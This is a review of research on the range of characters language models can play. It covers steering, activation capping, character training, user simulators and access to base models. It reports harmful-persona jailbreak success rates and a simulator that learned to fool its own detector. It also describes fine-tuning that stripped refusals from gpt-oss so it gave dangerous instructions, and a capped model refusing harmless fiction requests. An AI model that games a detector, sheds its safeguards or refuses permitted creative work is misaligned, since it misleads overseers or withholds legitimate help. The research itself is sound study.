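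The food truck owner example suggests that steering can change a character's mood as a scene develops, which a fixed prompt does poorly. But he is still a stock character. The 91 per cent figure is a maximum across model families.

Adding vectors to combine traits assumes that the combination is just the sum of its parts. Zai and colleagues tested this assumption with more than 2,100 fictional characters. They generated a self-description for each character with Llama 3.1 70B and scored it on eight ways of thinking taken from the psychologist Carl Jung. To find the direction for a pair, such as exploring possibilities and checking their logic, they ranked the characters by the sum of both scores. They then had a model answer questions as the top ten and the bottom ten characters, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations.

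Zai and colleagues then looked for the mixture of the two single vectors that came closest to this joint direction. Across twelve pairs, the matching single vectors came closer than unrelated ones, but they left a substantial part unexplained. The model's activations for someone both inventive and logical therefore differ from a combination of its activations for an inventive person and for a logical one. Zai and colleagues leave open whether the unexplained part affects what the model writes.

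*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors, combining up to four at a time, and found practical limits as well. Adding more vectors weakened both the traits and the coherence of the text, and no method it tried for combining them removed the problem. Vectors built from prompts meant to elicit a style also lost much of their effect when the task was to write an email or a summary. A novelist's character would need far more than four traits and would have to stay consistent from scene to scene.

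### Capping the assistant direction

Leaving the assistant's region can also weaken a model's safe behaviour, so Lu and colleagues developed a way to keep it there, called activation capping. It acts only when an activation falls below a minimum, τ, along the Assistant Axis. With v as the axis, scaled to length 1, and h·v as the activation's position along it,

h becomes h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

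If the minimum is 5 and an activation is at 2, the bracket gives −3, and subtracting −3 times v raises the activation to 5. An activation at 7 doesn't change. Ordinary steering would add the same amount to both, even though the second is already above the minimum.

The team set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the positions of 912,000 answers, some from the default assistant and some from other roles. This was about the average position of the assistant's own answers. They enforced the minimum at every token, across 8 neighbouring layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama.

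Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona and then asked for something harmful. Without capping, such prompts succeeded between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, with no measured loss on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A cut of that size would still leave a success rate of roughly 26 to 35 per cent. They chose the settings using results from these same tests, which probably makes the figures look a little better than they would on new ones.

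None of the four tests judged how well a model writes fiction or plays a character. In the conversation where Qwen played an information broker, the capped model still accepted the role, but it refused the user's questions or steered them towards ethical alternatives. That is sensible when a person wants help with insider trading, but in a crime novel it would be assistant-voice leakage. The cap might also weaken a rough or ironic narrator, since requests for such voices move a model away from the assistant too. The team tried a much looser cap, at the 1st percentile, which would leave more room for harmless characters, but compared the caps only on harmful answers and ability.

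## Models trained to play characters other than the assistant

Steering affects a model only while the steering vector is being added to its activations. Further training changes the weights, so the new voice stays, as it did in the copies of GPT-4o that were each trained on one novelist's work.

What a model learns from such training depends on how many speakers the data contains and whether the context identifies them. If a developer trains a tuned model on 10,000 posts by one night porter, the model can lower its loss by making the porter its default. It may then answer as him whatever the prompt contains, so one narrow voice has replaced another. If the 10,000 posts instead come from 1,000 people, and each post follows a description of its writer, a fixed default no longer helps, and the model has to work out from the context who is writing. This exercises the flexibility that Kang and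 colleagues think post-training removes.

### Characters from novels

*CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses novels, whose characters have known histories, to build a dataset, a set of open models and a way of scoring role-play. The dataset covers 17,966 characters from 771 books, and each message combines what a character says, does and thinks.

*ACTOR* (2026), which presents a later method for training literary role-play, explains that in CoSER training the model reads the scene and the other characters' lines and learns to predict one character's replies. A dinner with four guests therefore yields four sets of examples, one for each guest the model has to speak as. The model also learns to predict who will speak next and how the surroundings respond, so that it can run a scene with several characters.

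Wang and colleagues report that their 70-billion-parameter model matched or beat GPT-4o on their own evaluation and on three existing benchmarks. One of these, LifeChoice, tests whether a model can predict what literary characters decide at turning points, and their model was right 93.47 per cent of the time. However, predicting that a character will refuse a marriage is easier than writing the refusal in her voice, and a model may remember the plot of a well-known novel from pretraining.

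The choice of characters also affects how broad the training is. *OSPD* (2026), which trains models to stay consistent with a persona, starts from the same collection but keeps only 8,932 characters. It drops 2,814 with little documentation and 3,247 with fewer than five conversations, and then those whose records are too short. These filters are sensible for training data, but they remove characters who appear briefly and say little, so a novel's night porter would probably be dropped. *OSPD* also uses GPT-5.1 to reduce each remaining character to a summary of under 100 tokens with a name, a role and two or three core traits. These summaries resemble the persona prompts that lead tuned models into caricature, so a model would have to learn to develop a few traits into a particular person.

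A developer can also reward good performances instead of training the model to imitate the text. The model plays a scene, a judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring performances more likely. The CoSER evaluation suits this approach because its LLM judges list specific flaws and rate the severity of each, much as the rater did in the test of villains. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains on CoSER's books, along with social media posts, Telegram messages and other novels. It tests role-play on 100 conversations from books in the training data and 100 from other books. Similar gains on both sets would suggest that the model learned a general skill rather than only the characters in its training data.

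*ACTOR* offers some evidence of this kind of transfer. It trains a model to prefer the behaviour that fits a character at a given point in the story, without using any CoSER dialogues. The trained models improved overall on the CoSER evaluation, though not on every dimension. But one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, served as the judge throughout, and the test characters came from literature, as the training characters did. *OdysSim* (2026) uses a much wider mixture of more than 40 datasets, including CoSER, film dialogue, telephone conversations and tennis press conferences. This mixture is closer than any collection of novels to the variety of speakers in a pretraining corpus.

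Companies that sell conversations with characters also impose limits outside the model. Character.AI, where users create characters for one another to chat with, announced in October 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chats. This rule restricts access to the characters without changing how well the model can play them. Similarly, a filter that blocks finished replies can make a platform's characters seem tamer than the model alone would make them.

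### One character trained into the assistant

Some developers want a different default character, not a wider range. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of the character training that companies such as Anthropic use. They applied it to the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and gave each model eleven different personas in turn, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. The training has three stages:

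1. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the model in training answers the same prompts in its usual manner. Direct preference optimisation then teaches the smaller model to prefer the in-character answers.
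3. The partly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers fine-tune it on all 12,000 texts.

The last stage is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. The conversations varied much more in their prose than the reflections did, and Maiya and colleagues found that this variety led to better writing after training. In one conversation, a pair of sarcastic models discussed at length what it is like to watch paint dry.

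The team tested whether the new character had become the default by asking each model 500 questions, with added instructions to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier tried to identify the persona from the answer. Models given only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant, while the trained models kept their characters best on average.

In a harder test, the original assistant wrote the first answer, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second answer. On the simulator account, the first answer is evidence that the speaker is the original assistant. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the intended persona in the second answer, as an F1 score (1 is perfect).

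| Model | After the preference stage | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

These scores show that training can give a model a new character that resists contrary evidence in the context. This is useful for a company that wants a stable assistant, but the same resistance makes an ordinary assistant hard to turn into another character, such as a porter. The tests measure whether a sarcastic model stays sarcastic, and the obvious next step is to test whether it can still play an earnest character.

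Another result points to narrowing. Maiya and colleagues tested assistants from three companies. They repeatedly offered each model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge worked out the choice from the reply. The average correlation between the models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The assistants had become much more like one character, with stronger likes and dislikes than any of them had before.

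The new characters are still assistants. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, casual and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. When asked about vaccines, the sarcastic version mentioned that it was "just a language model". Maiya and colleagues describe the training as changing manner more than content. The malicious persona was an exception, because its constitution called for misleading advice. Under that persona, Llama's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, fell from 45.9 to 34.1 per cent.

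GLM 4.5 Air judged the trained models more coherent than steered ones in 78 to 94 per cent of comparisons. It had also taught the trained models their personas, so it may have favoured answers like its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circularity and recommend human raters.

### The human side of the chat

Assistant training does not teach a model to play the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM-8b to write the user's messages. They took 343,951 English conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted. The model learned to write the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker where the real user had ended the conversation.

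The summaries are deliberately vague. They direct the simulated user to a task but leave the wording and the order of details to the model, which would only repeat a complete summary.

Naous and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 3 8B and also tried the tuned version. They tested the resulting models on the human messages in PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, using perplexity, where lower is better. The model that started from the tuned version scored 27.25. The one that started from the base version scored 7.42 when given the user's goal and 14.92 without it. Tuning therefore had an effect that the same further training did not remove. Starting from the tuned version did less harm with a 1B model, which scored 18.45.

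Without further training, however, the tuned Llama predicted WildChat users better than its base version did (21.40 against 48.13, where lower is better), the reverse of what Kang and colleagues found. The most likely reason is the prompt, since a base model given chat-format instructions instead of a bare transcript may not identify the task.

Naous and colleagues also tested whether a simulated user stays in its role. In each of 2,000 conversations, the user asks a quiz question with several possible answers, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A user who needed the answer couldn't give it, so trying to answer breaks the role. The prompted GPT-4o stayed in the role only 38.85 per cent of the time and otherwise tried to answer, which is a very clear form of assistant-voice leakage. The smaller GPT-4o mini leaked less, staying in the role 80.20 per cent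 of the time, and UserLM-8b stayed in it 93.95 per cent of the time.

The team then had simulated users bring 65 programming and maths problems to GPT-4o. The assistant scored 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as the more realistic estimate. But UserLM-8b introduced demands that were not in the original problem, such as a ban on Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions, which the GPT-4o users rarely did. These additions may explain part of the gap. Real people would have to work through the same problems with GPT-4o to show which score is closer to its performance with real users.

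### Rewarding a simulated user for passing as human

Models trained only to imitate users tend to wander or leave before they have explained what they want. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues add reinforcement learning to correct this. Their model, UserLM-2.0, starts from the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The team first trained it on user messages from a newer and larger release of WildChat, keeping 199,249 conversations in which the user wrote more than once. They then let it talk to an assistant and scored each conversation:

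reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's goals that come up. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier, which the team trained to distinguish real users from simulated ones, labels the conversation as real. Termination adds 0.2 if the simulated user leaves once every goal has come up and subtracts 0.2 if it leaves too soon. A natural conversation that covers four goals out of five and then stops scores 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6, but a quality of 0 would make the whole score 0.

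When the team left the classifier unchanged, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so in the final method they retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

The next table compares UserLM-2.0 with earlier simulators and real users. The two middle columns give the average score for sounding human, first from a classifier trained to recognise that simulator and then from the commercial detector Pangram. A valid conversation passes the quality check, ends properly, covers at least 80 per cent of the goals and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. All figures are percentages.

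| Writer of the user's messages | Goals covered | Own classifier | Pangram | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2 | 12.7 | 40.2 | 13.0 |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0 | 25.3 | 50.7 | 27.8 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 9.4 | 59.2 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 96.0 | 96.4 | 85.1 | 80.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the prompted assistants, but it sounded much too polished and used a median of 83 words per goal, compared with 59 for UserLM-2.0 and 34 for real users. Prompted assistants also tended to reveal too much at once. Those analysed mentioned 70 to 77 per cent of what they wanted in their first message, compared with 56 per cent for real users.

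Reinforcement learning made UserLM-2.0 much more useful as a simulator, but its score on the classifier trained on its own conversations fell from 25.3 to 9.4. Its score on a third detector, which the team trained on all the simulators together, fell from 50.7 to 36.1. Only its Pangram score rose. The overall pass rate still rose slightly, because a conversation counts as natural if any one detector accepts it. The simulator probably developed habits that its own classifier could easily learn. That would give it a narrower range than the model it started from, even though more of its conversations are usable.

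The team also tried other ways to reward naturalness, and some of them did more harm than having no such reward.

| Naturalness reward | Passed at least one detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| LLM judge, score from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| LLM judge, choice between simulated and real | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Classifier trained once | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Classifier retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |

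The results for LLM judges are a reason to worry about training role-play on a judge's score. Gul and colleagues suggest that naturalness is a property of a whole body of text, which a judge can't infer from a few examples or instructions. The same probably applies to a novelist's voice. A judge's list of flaws can teach a model to avoid contradictions, but the model can also learn to score well while sounding less like the character.

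Before reinforcement learning, UserLM-2.0 already sounded more human than UserLM-8b, which started from a base model. But the comparison favoured UserLM-2.0, because the test conversations came from the newer WildChat release it had been trained on. The result therefore doesn't show whether a base or a tuned model is a better starting point.

### Testing the assistants that result

Developers use simulated users partly to train assistants, so a simulator's narrow range can affect the finished assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with real people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, by reinforcement learning, each against a different simulated user. The main simulators all came from the same tuned model, Qwen2.5 14B. One was simply prompted to play a user.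 Two others made the prompted user more realistic, by opening with a real person's first message or by adding descriptions such as "Be Impatient". The last was fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.

In the main experiment, 283 people worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. They saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from there for at least five turns. The assistant trained against the simplest prompted user won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained original, so the training made no detectable difference. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned user won 58.1 per cent against the original and 57.3 per cent against the other trained assistant.

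The human testers did not try the two assistants trained against the more realistic prompted simulated users. In an automated comparison on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, those assistants beat the original assistant 59.9 and 61.3 per cent of the time. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulated user beat it 68.4 per cent of the time, so better prompting probably recovers some of the benefit of fine-tuning.

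Using a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, and with a 32B one the assistant's win rate over the original rose to 75.0 per cent. Making the prompted simulator larger brought no significant gain. Suh and colleagues suggest that a more capable assistant prompted to play the user writes more fluently but no more like a person, whereas a larger model fine-tuned on human messages captures more of their variety.

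Testing an assistant only with the simulated user it trained with can also overstate its performance. One assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 with the simple prompted user it had trained with, but 72.9 with the fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 82.5 with that user.

These results favour fine-tuning on human data even when the starting point is a tuned model. They don't show that the fine-tuned simulator has a wide range, because the users in WildChat are all talking to a chatbot. Naous and colleagues likewise say their model imitates a broad general audience, and leave simulating particular groups of users to later work.

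### Real speakers in public meetings

Recordings of public meetings provide many turns by the same named people. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, collected recordings of an appeal court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand, totalling 1.72 million words. Zoom highlights the current speaker and shows their name, so software could match each turn to a person across many meetings. GPT-5 then wrote a profile of each speaker and labelled every turn with its purpose, such as proposing a motion or asking for clarification.

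The researchers fine-tuned three large models on these transcripts and compared them with the same models given only a detailed prompt. Average perplexity on the real speakers' words was 20.37 for the prompted models and 6.64 for the fine-tuned models with labels. Some of that difference came from the labels, since knowing that a speaker is about to call a vote makes the words easier to predict. When the prompted models also had labels, their average perplexity was 14.37.

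To test whether the speakers stayed recognisable, Merrill and Srivastava ran long simulated meetings, had a classifier name the speaker of each turn, and compared its accuracy in the first and last tenth of each meeting. A fall from 40 to 27 per cent, for example, would be a drift of 0.13. Average drift, ignoring direction, was 0.128 with prompting and 0.080 after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned models drifted less in 12 of 18 matched comparisons. These averages may understate the improvement, because rises in accuracy also count as drift and the fine-tuned speakers often became easier to recognise as a meeting went on. A longer transcript may help these models because each turn adds context in the form they were trained on.

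A model can portray a speaker consistently without portraying them accurately. The classifier identified the right speaker for 33 per cent of turns from the fine-tuned Qwen model with labels, up from 15 per cent with a prompt alone, which is close to chance with about seven speakers in each setting. The models were better at producing lines a given speaker might plausibly have said than lines only that speaker would say.

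Human judges could not detect this weakness because they saw only four turns at a time and had to say which of two excerpts came from a real meeting. They were right about 45 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. So the generated excerpts sounded like a real meeting, but a councillor's colleagues might well have noticed that the imitation didn't sound like her.

### Checking for breadth

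Sorensen and colleagues (2025) train directly for breadth with a method called Spectrum Tuning, which uses data from more than 40 sources to train a model to cover the many valid answers some questions have and to match how often each occurs. They report that ordinary post-training makes a model worse at adjusting to examples that contradict its priors, and that their method often improves on both the base and the tuned versions of a model. If persona range is lost because tuning damages a model's ability to condition on context, this training is close to what would repair it. However, much of the data concerns preferences, judgments and numbers, so a model could learn how opinions are distributed across a population and still express all of them in the assistant's prose.

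The tandem models of Kang and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the base model unchanged. A good test of any method that changes the weights would use speakers unlike those in the training data. Researchers could give UserLM-8b the hospital porter's earlier forum posts and measure how well it predicts his next one, then do the same with a model trained on novels and with one trained to be loving. They should compare each model with the checkpoint it started from and, where one exists, the untouched base model.

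If training on novels taught a model to use its context, it should predict the porter's writing better than its starting checkpoint does, and its advantage should grow as the context includes more of his lines. A model that had only acquired a new default would do well on fictional characters but make the porter sound like a minor character in a novel. Giving the model posts by several porters would also show whether it writes them all as the same man.

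## Access to base models and its effect on research

Researchers can compare a retrained model with its base model only if the developer lets them use the base model. For several years the best-known base models belonged to OpenAI, which sold access to them online. OpenAI has since withdrawn them, and most base models that outsiders can now use come from companies and institutes that publish weights for anyone to download.

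### The end of OpenAI's base models

Most of the dates come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of retired models. The June 2024 date comes from Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | OpenAI announces that it will withdraw code-davinci-002 on 23 March |
| 6 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the retirement of the GPT-3 base models (ada, babbage, curie and davinci) and, again, of code-davinci-002 |
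| 4 January 2024 | These models shut down, and babbage-002 and davinci-002 replace the four GPT-3 models |
| 14 June 2024 | Microsoft's cloud service stops running code-davinci-002 for existing customers |
| 28 October 2024 | OpenAI stops new fine-tuning of babbage-002 and davinci-002 |
| 28 September 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of babbage-002 and davinci-002 |

Programmers knew code-davinci-002 as Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had offered as a free trial since 2021. People who studied simulated text, including janus, saw it as the base model of the GPT-3.5 series, and OpenAI later listed it as a base model too. In the email ending the service, reproduced in the OpenAI user forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI explained that its newer GPT-3.5 models had become good at code and told customers to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo. That was reasonable advice for programmers, but GPT-3.5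 Turbo is a tuned model, so it could not replace code-davinci-002 for anyone who wanted a base model.

The three days' notice caused a protest. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an essay from the same week, counted 96 computer science papers with Codex in their abstracts and called this a likely undercount. Without the exact model, nobody could tell whether a failed replication was due to the original paper or the newer model. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* quotes OpenAI's Twitter reply promising to "continue to support it for researchers". The essay criticized this offer because applicants had to fill out a form without knowing who counted as a researcher, how long approval would take or when access would end. OpenAI did keep the model running for a while, and its *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records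 a 15-minute fault on 2 June, ten weeks after the announced shutdown.

In *GPT-4 API general availability* (2023), OpenAI said it was retiring the GPT-3 models to make better use of its computing capacity and to invest in its chat service. It had no plans to release new models publicly through the older service, which continued a given text. OpenAI gave only selected researchers access to the base version of GPT-4.

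That left davinci-002 as the most capable base model OpenAI offered to the public. On its *davinci-002* page, OpenAI rates the model's intelligence "Low" and gives its knowledge cutoff as September 2021. In September 2025 the company announced that it would retire both remaining base models, citing declining usage, and recommended a tuned model, GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5 mini, as a replacement. By November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed the two base models among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the retirement having gone ahead on schedule.

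### Branching continuations

janus studied base models with Loom, a program they had written that asks a model for several continuations of the same text. The user reads them, keeps one or cuts it off partway, and asks for several more from that point. With four continuations at each of ten steps, there are more than a million possible documents (4 to the power of 10), and the user explores a few of them.

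Choosing a continuation also affects who speaks next, because the chosen text becomes part of the context. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a base model gave the night porter a 20 per cent chance before the context contained any of his posts. The chance that at least one of four continuations is his is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. If the user keeps that one, and he was 20 times as likely as the assistant to write it, he has an 83 per cent chance of writing the next. A tuned model that starts at 0.1 per cent would need nearly 700 continuations to have an even chance of producing him once, and even if the user kept that one, his chance of writing the next would be only 2 per cent. Loom therefore depends on a model whose continuations differ from one another.

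In *Impressions from base GPT-4*, a LessWrong forum discussion, janus describes generating four 100-token continuations at a time with the GPT-4 base model and choosing one to continue. At least one was almost always good enough. The model imitated janus's voice and opinions well, but when janus stopped picking passages they might have written themselves, the voice drifted, sometimes into continental philosophy. The imitation therefore depended partly on janus's selection. In the tandem models of Kang and colleagues, a tuned model does the selecting, which makes it repeatable.

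janus also noticed how the model worked out who was writing. After a few careful paragraphs it inferred a good deal about janus. With less text it made them more typical than they are, with a more conventional background and more fanatical views, and these errors mostly disappeared as they wrote more. This resembles the caricature that persona prompts produce, but it happened in a model that had no assistant tuning. Too little information about a person may therefore be enough to produce a stereotype. The evidence is one user's impressions, and readers could not check them against the text, because janus was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share what the model had written.

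GPT-4's base model was harder to redirect than older base models. janus could lead code-davinci-002 almost anywhere by choosing among its continuations, but the GPT-4 base model tended to stick to its initial interpretation of the prompt even after janus added text that contradicted it. The pseudonymous writer gwern suggested in reply that a model trained on more and better data makes stronger inferences from every detail.

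The porter example shows how this could look like stubbornness. Suppose a weaker and a stronger model both start with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of the porter, and each line he writes multiplies those odds by 2.7 for the weaker model and by 10 for the stronger. After three lines, the odds are about 5 to 1 for the weaker model and 250 to 1 for the stronger. If two lines in the assistant's manner follow, and each divides the odds by the same factors, the weaker model favours the assistant, while the stronger one still favours the porter by 2.5 to 1. A large base model might thus hold a well-established character better than a small one and also be worse at changing to another midway.

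Some methods are also hard to use on tuned models. gwern describes generating many continuations and keeping the one the model gives the highest probability, which he found greatly improved the output of GPT-3's base models. He argues that reinforcement learning distorts a tuned model's probabilities too much for this ranking to be meaningful. OpenAI had also stopped reporting those probabilities.

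### Who publishes base weights

Developers in late 2026 fall into three groups. The examples below are models whose position is clear, and a company can appear in more than one row.

| What outsiders can use | Examples |
|---|---|
| Base and tuned weights | DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, Trinity Large, Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3 8B and 14B |
| Tuned weights only | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3 32B |
| A tuned model through the company's own service | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash |

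The largest base model in the table is the base version of V4 Pro, which DeepSeek lists at 1.6 trillion parameters, about 67 times the size of the largest model that Kang and colleagues compared. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) dates the model's release to 23 April 2026. At roughly one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of twenty 80-gigabyte processors, so most university groups could download it but not run it. Access to the base version through a cloud service would help them more than the download does.

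OpenAI and Anthropic say they restrict access to weights to help prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). That is a better reason for publishing no weights than for publishing only the tuned version, because anyone who has the tuned weights can train them further and remove much of the caution that tuning added. When OpenAI retired its old base models, it cited computing capacity in 2023 and low demand in 2025, not misuse. Competition probably matters too, since a base model would save a rival the most expensive part of development and let it build whatever assistant it liked.

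### Assistant text in pretraining data

Newer pretraining collections contain more text written by chatbots, some of it from the web and some added deliberately by developers. According to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*, developers typically add instruction data (requests paired with good answers) in the later phases of pretraining. A model trained this way is still a base model, although it learned partly from text written by an assistant.

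The American company Arcee AI published two base versions of its 400-billion-parameter model that differ in their exposure to instruction data. In *Trinity Large*, the company describes Trinity-Large-Base as its best checkpoint after the full 17 trillion tokens of pretraining. TrueBase is an earlier checkpoint from the same run, taken after 10 trillion tokens and without any instruction data. Researchers could give both models the same unfinished forum posts and count how often each one responds as an assistant. This comparison would not isolate the effect of instruction data, because the later checkpoint also had 7 trillion more tokens of training, and Arcee had by then lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model.

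The available results for other models show little sign that newer base models are worse at imitating people. Qwen3 base models did about as well as Qwen2.5 base models on Kang and colleagues' Reddit threads, and newer Qwen base models also predicted people better in the psychology experiments that Binz and colleagues used. However, both tests gave the models human writing or a record of human behaviour to continue, which would largely keep out a chatbot's voice. A default toward an assistant's voice would be easiest to see with little or no context, for example by having old and new base models write documents without a prompt and counting the chatbot transcripts.

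The effect is likely to be much smaller than that of tuning. If a corpus contained twice as much assistant text relative to the porter's kind of writing, his starting odds in the example would fall from 1:4 to 1:8. After three of his lines, his probability would be 71 per cent instead of 83. In the invented tuned model, where his starting odds were 250 times lower than 1:4, the same three lines raised his probability to only 2 per cent. The calculation assumes that the new text changes only how common the assistant is. The text could also change how the model writes other speakers, which the calculation leaves out.

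janus found that the GPT-4 base model often became as repetitive as a tuned model when its prompt contained text written by a tuned model. A researcher who opens a base model's prompt with a character sketch by ChatGPT may therefore get some of ChatGPT's manner in the output.

Base models from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 make a useful control, because their training text can contain very little of ChatGPT's output. Retiring davinci-002 removes one of these models. Researchers can still use BLOOM, an open model that the 2023 essay on Codex recommended as a way to avoid depending on OpenAI's decisions. But BLOOM is old, and researchers comparing it with newer models would have trouble separating the influence of chatbot text from that of other changes in training.

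### Recovering a base model from a tuned one

When a developer publishes only the tuned weights, further training may undo some of the tuning. The best-known case is OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. Within two weeks, the researcher Jack Morris had published a version of gpt-oss-20b that he described as returned to something like its base state. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) reports that he first tried to get base-like behaviour with clever prompts, which didn't work. He then briefly trained the model on ordinary web text, changing well under 1 per cent of its parameters. He reasoned that if the knowledge from pretraining was still in the weights, a small change should be enough to bring it back.

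The new model stopped writing out its reasoning, continued ordinary text, and gave a wider range of responses. It also gave dangerous instructions that the original would refuse to give, and it reproduced passages from three of the six copyrighted books that Morris tried. The success of such a small change supports the view that tuning hides a base model's habits more than it erases them. The failure of prompting is harder to reconcile with Marks and colleagues' observation that tuned models typically act like base models outside the chat format. Models may differ in this respect, since OpenAI had trained gpt-oss heavily to reason before answering.

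The model still showed some assistant behavior. When a prompt was laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant, it sometimes answered as a polite chatbot, and in its original chat format it could still reason through problems, though less well. The polite answers are not necessarily left over from tuning, because any base model trained on chatbot transcripts might continue such a prompt in the same way.

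Morris claims only that he recovered the base model's distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to text, "with some error", and not its original weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the error, because the company has not published the real base model. Repeating the procedure on a model whose base version is public would allow a check, and Morris planned to work on Qwen models next. It would be useful to apply Kang and colleagues' measurements to the tuned, recovered and original versions, because free-running text can look very different from an assistant's and still contain few distinct speakers.

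Even a perfect recovery of gpt-oss's base model might not have the persona range of an older base model. Critics suspected that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss largely on text written by other models, and found it weak at creative writing. If they are right, the base model may have had a narrow range before any tuning.

### Which models the evidence covers

Researchers with access to both the base and tuned versions of a model can separate what post-training adds from what was there before. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) did this for a model's habit of agreeing with a user's stated opinion. The researchers traced the habit to particular attention heads in a tuned model, then found the same heads in its base version. The ten strongest heads that carry the user's opinion had more than twice the effect in the tuned model (0.116 against 0.051), while the heads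 that retrieve the answer had barely changed. Without the base version, the researchers could not have told whether post-training had created the mechanism or strengthened it.

The researchers also had to control for differences in prompts, because the base model had no chat format. They ran the tuned model a second time with the base model's wording but kept the chat format, so that wording could not explain the difference between the models. Studies of personas rarely separate the effects of wording and chat format.

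Most matched comparisons of persona range use models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The main exception is the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues, which used the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They could run it because they work at Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can repeat it. The experiment measured whether the assistant's preferences leak into a story, not how many speakers either version can write. Almost nothing is therefore known about the persona range of the base models behind GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude and Gemini, or about how much of it tuning removed.

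Extrapolating from small models could understate or overstate the loss of persona range in frontier models. The gap between base and tuned models grew with each generation of Qwen, which might mean that frontier models have lost more. But frontier models also follow persona prompts better, so users may notice the loss less.

Retiring a model also makes it impossible to rerun the studies that used it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues based their claim of algorithmic fidelity on a GPT-3 base model, and OpenAI shut down all its GPT-3 base models in January 2024. Researchers can test the method on another base model but can't rerun the original study. Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, which fine-tuned GPT-4o on novelists' books, will soon be impossible to rerun too. OpenAI plans to end self-service fine-tuning for existing customers on 6 January 2027 and to retire its remaining GPT-4o versions,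 including the fine-tuned copies, on 14 January.

### The case for and against wider access

The main argument for restricting base models is the harm they can do. Harmful outputs returned in Morris's model once its refusals were removed, and a base model never had refusals. A base model also reproduces the prejudice in its training text and can recite copyrighted books. Tuning offers some protection against all of this, at least when people can use the model only through a company's service.

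But this argument is stronger for more capable models. A company has good reason to be careful with the base version of its newest model, which could be far more useful to somebody planning an attack than anything already public. The same reasoning hardly applies to davinci-002, because openly released models that came later are much more capable. OpenAI could publish the weights of its retired base models at little risk, which would restore the reproducibility at issue in the 2023 protest.

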